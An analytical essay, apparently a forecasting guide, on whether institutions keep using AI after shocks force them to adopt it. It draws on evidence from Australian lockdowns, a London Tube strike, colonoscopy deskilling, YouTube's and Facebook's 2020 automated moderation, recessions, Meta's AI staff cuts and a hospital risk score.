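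This cause is probably weaker for AI. A system that sorts benefit claims works equally well whether or not the neighbouring agency has one, so the 45% should not be applied to AI. Coordination matters more where institutions exchange work, for example if insurers start to expect requests in the format that hospitals' AI systems produce. Wide adoption may also protect directors from blame. A director who is the only one letting AI decide claims takes a large personal risk, but if 49 others do the same, the director can call it standard practice. That protection could act like C in the model, though its size is a guess.

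### Sunk investment: Australia's lockdowns

Australia had one national lockdown of about six weeks in early 2020. After that, local outbreaks kept Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory under restrictions for an average of 143 days longer than the rest of the country. Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025), in *A new equilibrium*, used this difference to measure how extra time in lockdown affected working habits. Their data cover about 10,000 office workers in larger cities and come from a household survey that has asked the same people about home working since 2002.

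Before the pandemic, office workers in both groups of states worked 8% to 9% of their hours at home, and the two groups had followed similar trends for years. The economists therefore attribute the gap that opened in 2020 to the extra lockdown. To see how much of this effect lasted, they divide the gap in 2022–23 by the gap in 2020–21. They find that 49% of the effect lasted for doing any work at home, 36% for the share of hours worked at home, and 11% for working entirely at home.

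These ratios can show how persistence varies with the length of a shock, but they cannot replace the US figure for remote work because they leave out the part of the jump that all Australian states shared. The next table gives the effect on the share of hours worked at home, in percentage points.

| State or territory | Extra days in lockdown | Effect in 2020–21 | Effect in 2022–23 | Share remaining |
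|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 46 | 11.2 | 2.1 (not statistically significant) | at most about a fifth |
| New South Wales | 90 | 24.1 | 8.9 | 37% |
| Victoria | 206 | 34.9 | 12.3 | 35% |

Victoria had more than twice as many extra days as New South Wales and kept a larger increase, but both kept almost the same share of their initial increase. The extra days seem to have made the initial increase larger without making a greater share of it last. Between 46 and 90 days, however, the share that lasted went from nothing detectable to more than a third. Three places are too few to establish a threshold, and the ACT is small, but shocks of about six weeks and about three months seem to differ in how much of their effect lasts.

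Ketter and colleagues attribute the persistence of home working to choices that were expensive to undo. In the capitals of the states with long lockdowns, office vacancy rates rose to 3.5 times their earlier level. By early 2023, nearly a quarter of advertisements for office jobs there offered home working, compared with about 15% elsewhere, and a gap of 6 to 8 points lasted through 2024. Workers who moved house in 2022–23 settled 38 kilometres farther from the city centre than movers in the other states. Some of this evidence is indirect, such as a rise in Google searches for office chairs, for which the economists had no sales figures. Some people may also have moved because they already expected to keep working at home, in which case the move was a result of persistence as well as a cause.

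Lasting fear of infection is a rival explanation. Workers in the long-lockdown states reported more anxiety about COVID, but their general health was no worse, and the results barely changed when the economists controlled for this anxiety.

Like the Indian wallet, and unlike a house in the suburbs, a chatbot subscription costs little to set up, so an institution can start or stop using it within days. Sunk investment builds up later, when a hospital connects the system to its patient records, signs a multi-year contract or cuts the jobs of the people who used to do the work. Forecasters can find most of these steps in budgets and procurement notices, often months before they show up in usage figures.

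### Discovery: a strike on the London Underground

A shock can also push people into an option they would have preferred all along. In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike.

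Of these, 6,946 had made exactly the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after services resumed, the share travelling differently was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher among those the strike had forced to experiment than among the others, depending on how the first group was identified. The economists prefer the highest figure, which counts everyone who left their usual route during the strike as forced to experiment. Their summary for general readers, *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015), therefore says that about one in 20 kept a new route.

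That comparison has a weakness, since commuters who left their usual route may simply vary their journeys more. Comparing people by whether their own station closed avoids this problem, because commuters did not choose which stations closed. This gives an estimate of 2.6 points, which is probably too low because it ignores closed interchange stations. The records stop on 15 February, too early to show whether the new routes lasted.

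The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, which supports the idea that commuters had lacked information. Two days are too short for people to move house or sign contracts, so the strike isolates the effect of discovering an alternative fairly well. The Australian comparison mainly shows the effect of investing in one. Office workers in every state had already tried home working during the national lockdown, and the extra days mostly gave them time to arrange their lives around it. The two studies concern different decisions, but together they suggest that only a few people stay with an alternative after just trying it, and that many more stay once they have invested in it.

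Institutions may learn more from a forced move to AI than their employees would. Many doctors and officials already consult chatbots, but few of their institutions have let AI take over a whole task and compared the results.

A forced trial of AI could mislead managers, however. A commuter who tries a new route learns that morning how long it takes, and nobody else suffers if the choice is bad. A benefits director who hands claims to AI sees the queue shrink within a week, but may not hear about wrong refusals until appeals arrive months later, and meanwhile the applicants go without income. So although Larcom and colleagues could reasonably infer that commuters who kept a new route were better off, an agency's continued use of AI after a shock shows only that its managers prefer it.

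### Loss of the old way

The first three causes make the new option more attractive. An institution may also keep AI because it can no longer do the work without it. It loses the skills of departing staff immediately, and those who remain may lose theirs through lack of practice.

The best-known evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of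 the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the patients examined before and after differed in sex and sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could explain part of the drop.

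A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between the rates before and after AI almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

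Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss fades once the AI is gone, but their trial can't rule out a lasting one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

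Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted detection over three years at one centre. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial on that study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

In a US survey cited in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. But some skills can be lost without harm. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, those surgeons can treat many of these complications without opening it.

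Whether lost skills come back after the AI has gone is the subject of a purely theoretical paper. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models an organisation's ability to handle unfamiliar problems as a stock, z, between 0 and 1:

change in z = η × s × z² × (1 − z) − ρ × (1 − s) × z

Here s is the amount of independent problem-solving that people do, η is the speed at which practice builds ability, and ρ is the speed at which ability fades without it. AI that supplies finished answers lowers s. The z² term means that an organisation with little ability left rebuilds it very slowly, because it has few mentors and routines to learn from. If z falls below a certain level, ability fades faster than it is rebuilt and keeps shrinking even after the AI is switched off, an effect called hysteresis. If AI instead prompts people to explore more, ability grows.

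With Battu's illustrative values (η = 4, ρ = 1 and s = 0.85 without AI), the healthy level of z is about 0.95 and the point of no return is about 0.05, so an organisation would have to lose nearly all its ability before it was trapped. Other values would move that point, and nobody has measured these parameters in a real institution. But with Battu's values, a gradual loss of ability looks less dangerous than a mass departure, which can remove most of an organisation's ability in a month.

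The colonoscopy studies also looked at AI that only advised doctors, who still held the instrument and searched the screen. A caseworker whose claims go straight to an AI system gets no practice, so I don't take the Norwegian result as reassurance about that case.

### What is different about AI

Labour savings are the main reason to expect AI to last longer than telehealth did. A video appointment takes about as much of a doctor's time as an in-person visit, so a clinic gains little by insisting on video after an emergency. The invented benefits agency lets AI decide 10,400 claims a month at the peak of its use. If a caseworker needs an hour per claim and works 150 hours a month, returning those claims to people would take about 69 caseworkers, and the director would have to find the money for them.

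The number of posts the agency saves depends on how carefully people check the AI's decisions. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each decision, the agency needs about 17 reviewers and saves 52 posts. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, it needs 52 reviewers and saves only 17 posts. Weak oversight saves more posts, which makes a forced move to AI more likely to last.

AI also improves during a shock. An agency that adopts AI at the start of an 18-month recession will probably have a better system by the end, and a manager who rejected it in the first month has a reason to try again. By contrast, the wallet that Indian shops used changed little between November and February.

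Visible errors make a forced move to AI less likely to last. A hospital will probably drop an AI system sooner if the system harms a patient whose family can identify the cause than if it slightly raises the rate of missed diagnoses. Liability matters most when emergency legal protection expires, because a hospital that kept using the system would then have to pay for the system's mistakes. Returning staff can also restore the old way of working, particularly after a short shock, when they have not yet found other jobs.

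Partial use of AI is likely to outlast full delegation. In Australia, occasional home working lasted far better than working entirely from home. Similarly, having AI draft decisions for a caseworker to approve keeps much of the convenience of full delegation while leaving a person responsible. This is an analogy, and it could fail in an agency that has lost the caseworkers needed to approve the drafts, because full delegation would save the labour of replacing them.

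### Computing capacity in a surge

All of this assumes that providers could serve everyone who turned to AI at once. The supply of memory chips is already tight. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, and it expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, Android Authority, December 2026). An agency that wanted to run AI on its own new computers would face the same shortage.

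Limits on electricity and equipment also make new data centres unlikely to be ready in time for a shock that lasts a few months. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Asianet Newsable's report on it, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support.

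Existing data centres might be enough, depending on how widely demand rises. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) puts their electricity use in 2025 at about 485 terawatt-hours, so the IEA's projection implies growth of about 16% a year. Suppose critical roles account for 2% of data centres' work and a shock triples that work. The total load would rise by 4%, or about three months of normal growth, and providers could probably absorb that by postponing less urgent work. If employers everywhere turned to AI together and the load rose by half, the increase would equal almost three years of growth. Electricity is only a rough measure of computing, since newer chips do more with the same power, and the 2% is invented. But the two cases differ by enough that better figures would not change the conclusion.

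A shortage of AI capacity would probably limit how much institutions shift to AI more than how long the shift lasts. Providers would probably serve customers with guaranteed capacity first, so institutions that already used AI heavily could expand their use while newcomers waited. Higher prices could still lead some institutions to reverse the shift later, because keeping AI would save them less money.

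### A checklist for scoring persistence

Each row of the checklist scores +1 if the evidence favours persistence, −1 if it favours reversal, and 0 if it is mixed or missing. The time limits in the second row come from the Australian results, and the other thresholds are judgements.

| Question | +1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the institution use AI for this task before the shock? | For at least 10% of decisions | Not at all |
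| How long will the usual way be unavailable? | More than three months | Less than six weeks |
| Do partner institutions expect AI-based work? | They have changed their own systems to fit it | They still require the old procedure |
| What would the institution have to undo? | A contract of several years, or abolished posts | A monthly subscription, with all posts still funded |
| Can trained staff return? | Fewer than half could return within a year | Most are on a recall list or in nearby posts |
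| Does AI still save money after the cost of review and corrections? | Yes, clearly | No |
| When will serious errors come to light? | After many months, or never | Within weeks, to someone who can stop the system |
| What happens to legal permission and liability? | Permanent permission or protection | Both end on a fixed date |
| Is computing capacity secure? | Guaranteed supply at a fixed price | No guarantee, with prices rising |

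A high score means AI is likely to stay, whether or not it works well. Nobody has calibrated the total against past shocks, so it is better for ranking cases than for producing a ratio. A forecaster can use it to choose a ratio within the range seen after the pandemic, roughly 0.1 to 0.5. A higher ratio is justified only if labour savings are large and the staff have gone. The rows on earlier use and duration deserve the most weight. The Indian study supports both, and in Australia the occupations with more home working before the pandemic also kept more of it afterwards.

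The invented benefits agency scores +3. It gains one point each for its earlier use of AI, a long recession, abolished posts, savings, and errors that surface only on appeal. It loses one point for its recall list and one for a waiver that ends after 90 days. Suppose the director now runs the postponed accuracy test, publishes the results within weeks, and gives reviewers enough time that the savings become doubtful. The score for errors changes from +1 to −1, the score for savings drops to 0, and the total falls to 0.

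## Estimating the jump in paid work

A shock can push an employer towards AI by making its workers unavailable or unaffordable. If its offices suddenly close, an employer has about a day to decide how to get the work done, and it usually expects the staff back. An employer that runs short of money can spread its cuts over a year, and rarely expects to refill the posts. These situations need separate estimates, although some shocks, such as the mass staff cuts in US federal agencies, have features of both.

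### When workers become unavailable

YouTube published unusually detailed figures on what happened when it sent many of its human reviewers home in March 2020. It had about 10,000 reviewers, according to Tubefilter, a news site about online video. Normally, machine learning finds videos that may break YouTube's rules, and reviewers decide whether to remove them. Spokane Public Radio's *Facebook, YouTube warn of more mistakes as machines replace moderators* (2020) explained that reviewers could not do some of this work at home because of privacy and security concerns. YouTube announced that automated systems would "temporarily" start removing some videos without human review.

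YouTube could do this quickly because the software was already scanning the site. The company only had to stop waiting for a person's decision, and did not have to buy, connect or learn a new system.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options for how cautious the software should be. The company could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos online. Or it could let the software remove more videos, knowing that some of them broke no rules. It chose to remove more, citing viewers' safety. The choice also makes sense because YouTube can restore a wrongly removed video but can't undo the harm to someone who has already watched a dangerous one. In child safety and violent extremism, it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

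YouTube tried to limit the damage to creators. It withheld strikes, the formal penalties that can eventually cost creators their channels, unless it was very confident that a video broke the rules. It also put extra resources into appeals, which human reviewers decided.

The table compares the quarter when the offices closed with the first full quarter afterwards. The exact appeal counts come from MyJoyOnline, the reinstatements from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the extremism figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

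| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of all removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals rose by 5.3 million, but the estimated jump depends on how many removals would otherwise have been expected. Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* reports 5.9 million for late 2019, which supports a similar starting point. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* lists higher totals for earlier quarters, between 7.8 million and 9.8 million a quarter from late 2017 to mid-2018, although those totals wrongly included some copyright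 cases. If 9 million removals were expected, the jump would be only 2.4 million.

Removals are also an indirect measure of forced adoption, because a forecaster wants to know how many decisions the software made alone. Software first flagged about 90% of the videos that YouTube removed in late 2019, but people normally checked what it flagged. Counting those flags as decisions would make the work look almost fully automated before the pandemic and hide the later shift to software deciding alone.

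### What appeals reveal about errors

Half of the appeals succeeded, but that does not mean that half of the removals were wrong. Creators appealed less than 3% of removals, and they had more reason to appeal if they thought they had done nothing wrong. Someone who uploads spam from a throwaway account, for example, probably won't appeal.

If human reviewers decided the appeals correctly, the 161,000 reinstated videos are a minimum for the number of mistakes. A fuller estimate needs one more number:

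wrong removals = successful appeals ÷ share of wrongly treated creators who appeal

If every creator whose video was wrongly removed appealed, the software was wrong in 1.4% of removals. If a quarter of them appealed, the error rate was 5.6%, and if a tenth did, it was 14%, or 1.6 million videos. We can't tell from YouTube's figures which of these is closest, but an audit could show this if reviewers rechecked a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone had complained.

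The appeals are better evidence of the change between the two quarters. Creators appealed about the same share of removals in both (2.7% and 2.9%), but the share of removals that ended in reinstatement doubled. If creators whose videos were wrongly removed were equally likely to appeal in both quarters, the error rate doubled and the number of wrong removals roughly quadrupled. The true increase may be larger, since creators who received no strike had less reason to appeal. The quarters also overlap slightly. Creators have 30 days to appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, so some of the spring's appeals concerned videos removed in March.

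Appeals also miss every harmful video that the software left online. The Politico article *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (Scott and Kayali, 2020) reported both kinds of error across social media companies. Syrian activists who documented possible war crimes lost their accounts, often with no right of appeal. In France, campaigners counted over 40% more hate speech on Twitter and said the company removed less than 12% of those posts.

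### Why YouTube went back and Facebook only partly did

By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the software was less precise than people, who were especially important for judging hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. YouTube also needed reviewers' decisions to train the software. The reviewers were still available, and YouTube could see from appeals within weeks that accuracy was falling. A company that had dismissed its reviewers and offered no appeals might not have noticed the drop in accuracy and would have found it harder to return to human review.

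Facebook came closer to that position. It also sent its reviewers home in March and used its remaining review capacity for the most harmful content. Its vice-president of integrity acknowledged that it could not always offer appeals (Rosen 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*). Successful appeals fell from 2.3 million in the first quarter to 12,600 in the second, according to Scott and Kayali.

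A fall like that can happen when users lose the means of reporting errors, even if the software is no more accurate. The digital-rights group EFF analysed the same problem on Facebook's sister platform, Instagram. In the first quarter of 2020, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts as alleged terrorist content and restored 690 of them, 500 after an appeal. In the second, it removed more than 380,000, received no appeals and restored 70. The apparent error rate fell by almost 90% because users could no longer report errors. Facebook restored 533,000 posts in this category without any appeal, about 6% of those it acted on, so a company can find many errors without appeals if it looks for them.

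The changes lasted longer for some tasks than for others. Instagram acted on 481,000 posts showing child nudity or sexual exploitation in the second quarter, about half as many as in the first. By the third quarter the number was back to 1.0 million, and actions on suicide and self-injury had risen from 277,400 to 1.3 million (Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*). The company relied heavily on people in both categories. Facebook's removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million and then stayed at about that level, at 22.1 million. Rosen attributes that rise to better software and its extension to more languages. Facebook had begun some of this work before the offices closed, so the shock does not explain the whole rise.

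The longer decline in Facebook's own actions on suicide and self-injury also has more than one cause. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports 5 million actions in late 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Most of the drop had happened by the end of the first quarter, even though reviewers worked normally until March.

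Later in 2020, Facebook announced it would remove more posts automatically and leave reviewers the cases that needed nuance and context, as Silicon Republic's *Facebook plans to increase automated content moderation* reported. The same shock to the same kind of work therefore led one company to return to human review and another to make a partial, lasting change.

### When employers can no longer afford workers

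A recession gives employers a reason to replace workers who are still available. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, a 2016 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2018, Hershbein and Kahn tested whether employers did so after the 2008 financial crisis. Routine-biased change means machines or overseas workers take over tasks that follow set rules, which raises demand for people with other skills.

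The economists used a database of nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. They compared metropolitan areas that the recession hit hard with areas it hit less hard, much as Ketter and colleagues compared Australian states with longer and shorter lockdowns. Employers in the hard-hit areas did start to ask for more skills in their advertisements than employers elsewhere, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015, more than six years after the recession ended. The difference was largest in routine office occupations.

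Skill requirements stayed higher even after US unemployment had halved by the end of 2015, and investment in equipment rose more in the areas and firms where the requirements increased most. Both findings suggest that new technology played a part, and that employers weren't only being choosier because many people were looking for work.

How employers changed is less certain. According to Dutta, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Hershbein and Kahn lean towards the explanation that recessions close old-fashioned firms while modern ones survive. In an earlier version of their paper, they attribute most of the change to higher requirements within the same firms and occupations, which suggests that surviving firms also reorganised.

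The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* describes the effect as sizable. But the effect is on what employers asked of applicants, so a forecaster can't convert it into a share of tasks that machines took over. The study does support the claim that recessions can speed up automation and that the change can outlast them by years.

### Would the next recession replace office workers?

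In the 2024 speech *Crisis Amplifier?*, Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, argued that AI could make this pattern worse. Firms can buy automation while they are profitable but wait until a downturn to dismiss the workers it can replace. She cited research by Jaimovich and Siu, who found that nearly 90% of US job losses from automation since the mid-1980s came in the first year of recessions. An estimated 30% of jobs in advanced economies are at risk of replacement by AI, including skilled office jobs that earlier automation spared. Gopinath said she was "not making a prediction" but called this a significant risk.

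Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge of millions* quotes Murat Tasci, an economist at JPMorgan, who made a similar argument in 2025. When a firm reorganises work around new technology, it loses output while staff learn and systems change. The loss is smaller in a recession because the firm has fewer orders to fill. Tasci expects the next recession to spread AI through non-routine office work, such as analysis and planning. There is a precedent in US manufacturing, where employment fell by 26% between 2000 and 2019, mostly in steep drops during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

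The pandemic recession fits this argument poorly. US employment returned to its earlier level by mid-2022, little more than two years after the collapse, whereas after the 2008 crisis it took until 2014. Call centres, an obvious target for automation, kept adding staff worldwide until December 2023. If employers automated many jobs in 2020, they also hired enough people to offset the losses in total employment.

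But 2020 may be a poor guide to the next recession. Governments spent heavily to support employers and households, many layoffs were temporary, and the chatbots of the time could not do much office work. Gopinath and Tasci's argument only has to hold in a recession where money stays short and AI works well enough to replace people. The evidence from 2008 fits the first condition better, though it mostly concerns routine tasks. No recession has yet tested whether the argument holds for analysis and planning.

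### AI use and employment in 2026

The level of AI use expected without a shock has to be estimated from current use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed more people than average, so the share weighted by employment was higher, at 32%. Respondents expected the unweighted share to reach 22% within six months, which implies growth of about 0.7 percentage points a month.

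Firms' expectations are a reasonable starting point for estimating the trend. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use matched that figure by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The latest expectations look slightly optimistic. Use stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). By August, it ranged from about a fifth of the smallest employers to more than a third of the largest (Poleg, *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*).

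In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question to firms from whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether they used it in any business function. Joining the old series to the new one would make the change in wording look like a jump in AI use. Surveys of workers also give much higher figures than surveys of firms. About 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

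Economists disagree about whether this use is already reducing employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

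Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). This suggests that a weaker economy could explain the decline instead, at least in Canada. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising rapidly, and higher rates discourage hiring.

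Call centres show the same mixture. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry association says its call centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026).

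These results are compatible if employers have so far adjusted by hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have. We would expect this in good times if Gopinath is right, with dismissals following in a downturn. But Statistics Canada's result is equally consistent with AI having had little effect so far. The two explanations imply very different jumps in the next recession, so forecasters should give weight to both.

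### Meta's cuts without a recession

Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since tried to replace staff with AI by choice. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes a January plan for AI agents to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives considered cutting many teams by up to 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May, but the night before, it stopped planning a second round for November. Employees were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that the agents were not delivering the expected gains.

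InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the investigation (2026) gives some of those data. Changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220% in a year, but the number of new or updated features that reached users rose by only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%. A manager who judged the agents by the amount of code they wrote would have greatly overestimated how many people they could replace.

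AI took over more of the work in content review. In 2020, Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* predicted that dependence on human moderators would last. Meta (2026) said in March that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years, once the systems consistently beat its existing methods, and would keep people in charge of the most critical decisions. By June, AI was doing half of the work, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

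Employees later described wrongful removals, poor handling of languages other than English and teams cut to half or two thirds of their former size. Meta replied that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations (Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be accurate. If people make 100 mistakes and the software makes 87, those 87 may still fall mainly on users with unusual cases who can no longer reach anyone able to help.

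### From a list of tasks to a jump

A forecaster can estimate the jump at a particular employer from the tasks done there. Job titles are too broad, because one content reviewer may handle both spam and suicide threats.

1. List the tasks and the number of cases each involves, and mark the critical ones.
2. Mark the tasks that AI already does under supervision. These can change fastest, because the employer only has to remove the supervisor, as YouTube did.
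3. Estimate the share of each task that will be left without staff.
4. Cap the result at the share of cases that AI could decide alone within weeks.

For each task, the jump is then the smaller of two numbers:

share of cases left without staff

share AI could decide alone within weeks − share expected without the shock

The cap deserves the most attention. AI can take over a task within weeks if it already has access to the records, its decisions can take effect without new software, and the provider can supply enough capacity. Meta's experience is a reason to base the cap on the number of cases AI finishes correctly rather than on how much text or code it produces.

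A hypothetical electricity supplier handles 100,000 customer cases a month, each taking the same amount of staff time. An epidemic keeps 40% of its case handlers at home for three months.

| Task | Cases a month | AI's present role | Critical? | Share AI decides alone, expected | Cap within eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | 60,000 | Answers some alone, drafts the rest | No | 30% | 80% |
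| Disputed meter readings | 20,000 | Drafts decisions for approval | No | 0% | 60% |
| Payment plans for customers in debt | 15,000 | Drafts decisions for approval | Yes | 0% | 50% |
| Disconnections for non-payment | 5,000 | None, on a separate computer system | Yes | 0% | 0% |

If every task loses 40% of its staff, 6,000 payment plans have nobody to decide them. AI could take up to 7,500, so it takes all 6,000, along with 16,800 billing questions and 8,000 meter disputes. But 2,000 disconnection cases wait because AI is not connected to the disconnection system. The total jump is 30,800 cases, or about 31 percentage points, and AI now decides 30% of the critical cases.

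The supplier could instead move its remaining staff to the critical tasks, much as Facebook gave its reviewers the most harmful content. The supplier's staff can handle 49,200 cases a month, which covers all 20,000 critical ones. AI then takes 32,800 billing questions and meter disputes. The total jump is slightly larger, but none of it is in critical roles. This works only if the staff who normally answer billing questions know how to assess a payment plan, so a forecaster should ask about their training before the shock.

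The staff loss is a guess. If absences are again spread evenly, a 20% loss would give AI 3,000 critical cases. A 60% loss would give it 7,500, and the cap would take effect, adding 1,500 payment plans to the queue.

In a recession, the supplier has time to connect more systems. Suppose it cuts the same 40% of posts over 18 months and uses that time to let AI decide disconnections. With the cuts spread evenly, AI also takes 2,000 disconnection cases, and its share of critical decisions rises from 30% to 40%. The number of critical cases will also grow as the staff shrinks, because more customers will fall behind on their bills.

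A forecast for the whole economy can't examine every employer's tasks, but the 32% of employment in firms that already use AI gives a rough ceiling for a jump within weeks. That ceiling is generous, because a firm that uses AI for marketing may not have connected it to its payroll or safety systems. It no longer holds over a recession of a year or more, when how quickly firms can connect new systems matters more than how many use AI today.

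## Estimating the jump in health care

In March 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital system, Michigan Medicine, expected at least three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It planned a field hospital on an indoor running track for stable patients, and its doctors needed a way to choose whom to send there. Two weeks before the planned opening, the hospital decided to use the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score available in its patient-records software. Reuter reports in *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* that no peer-reviewed research had yet shown how well the score worked.

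### The Epic Deterioration Index

The index is a number from 0 to 100 that the software recalculates every 15 minutes from the patient's record. A higher number means a greater risk that the patient will die, need resuscitation or move to intensive care. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, 2021) reports that Epic trained the index on more than 130,000 hospital encounters but did not publish its structure. By 2021, more than 100 US hospitals were using it, but without a figure for 2019, a forecaster can't calculate the increase.

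The first independent test came from Michigan itself. In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Singh, Valley and colleagues followed 392 COVID hospital stays outside intensive care between 9 March and 20 May 2020. In 103 of them, the patient died, went on a ventilator or needed intensive care.

The researchers first measured discrimination, the chance that the index gives a higher score to a patient who will deteriorate than to one who won't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect index would get 1. The index reached 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84), with no difference by race or sex.

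At a high threshold of 68.8, the index flagged about 14% of patients, and 74% of those deteriorated, typically 24 hours after first crossing the threshold. But the sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients that the threshold caught, was only 39%. In round numbers, the index flagged 55 patients, 40 of them correctly. Doctors watching the flagged patients more closely would have had a day's warning for many of them. But the index missed 63 patients who deteriorated, so doctors could not have assumed that unflagged patients were safe.

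For the field hospital, staff instead needed to know which patients were safe to move. Among patients who had spent at least 48 hours in hospital without deteriorating, 90% of those whose score stayed at or below 37.9 remained well. One in ten of the patients moved to the field hospital on that basis would still have deteriorated. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's committee on such tools, told Reuter that this was not good enough to act on, although the hospital would have considered it if patients had far exceeded its capacity, which never happened.

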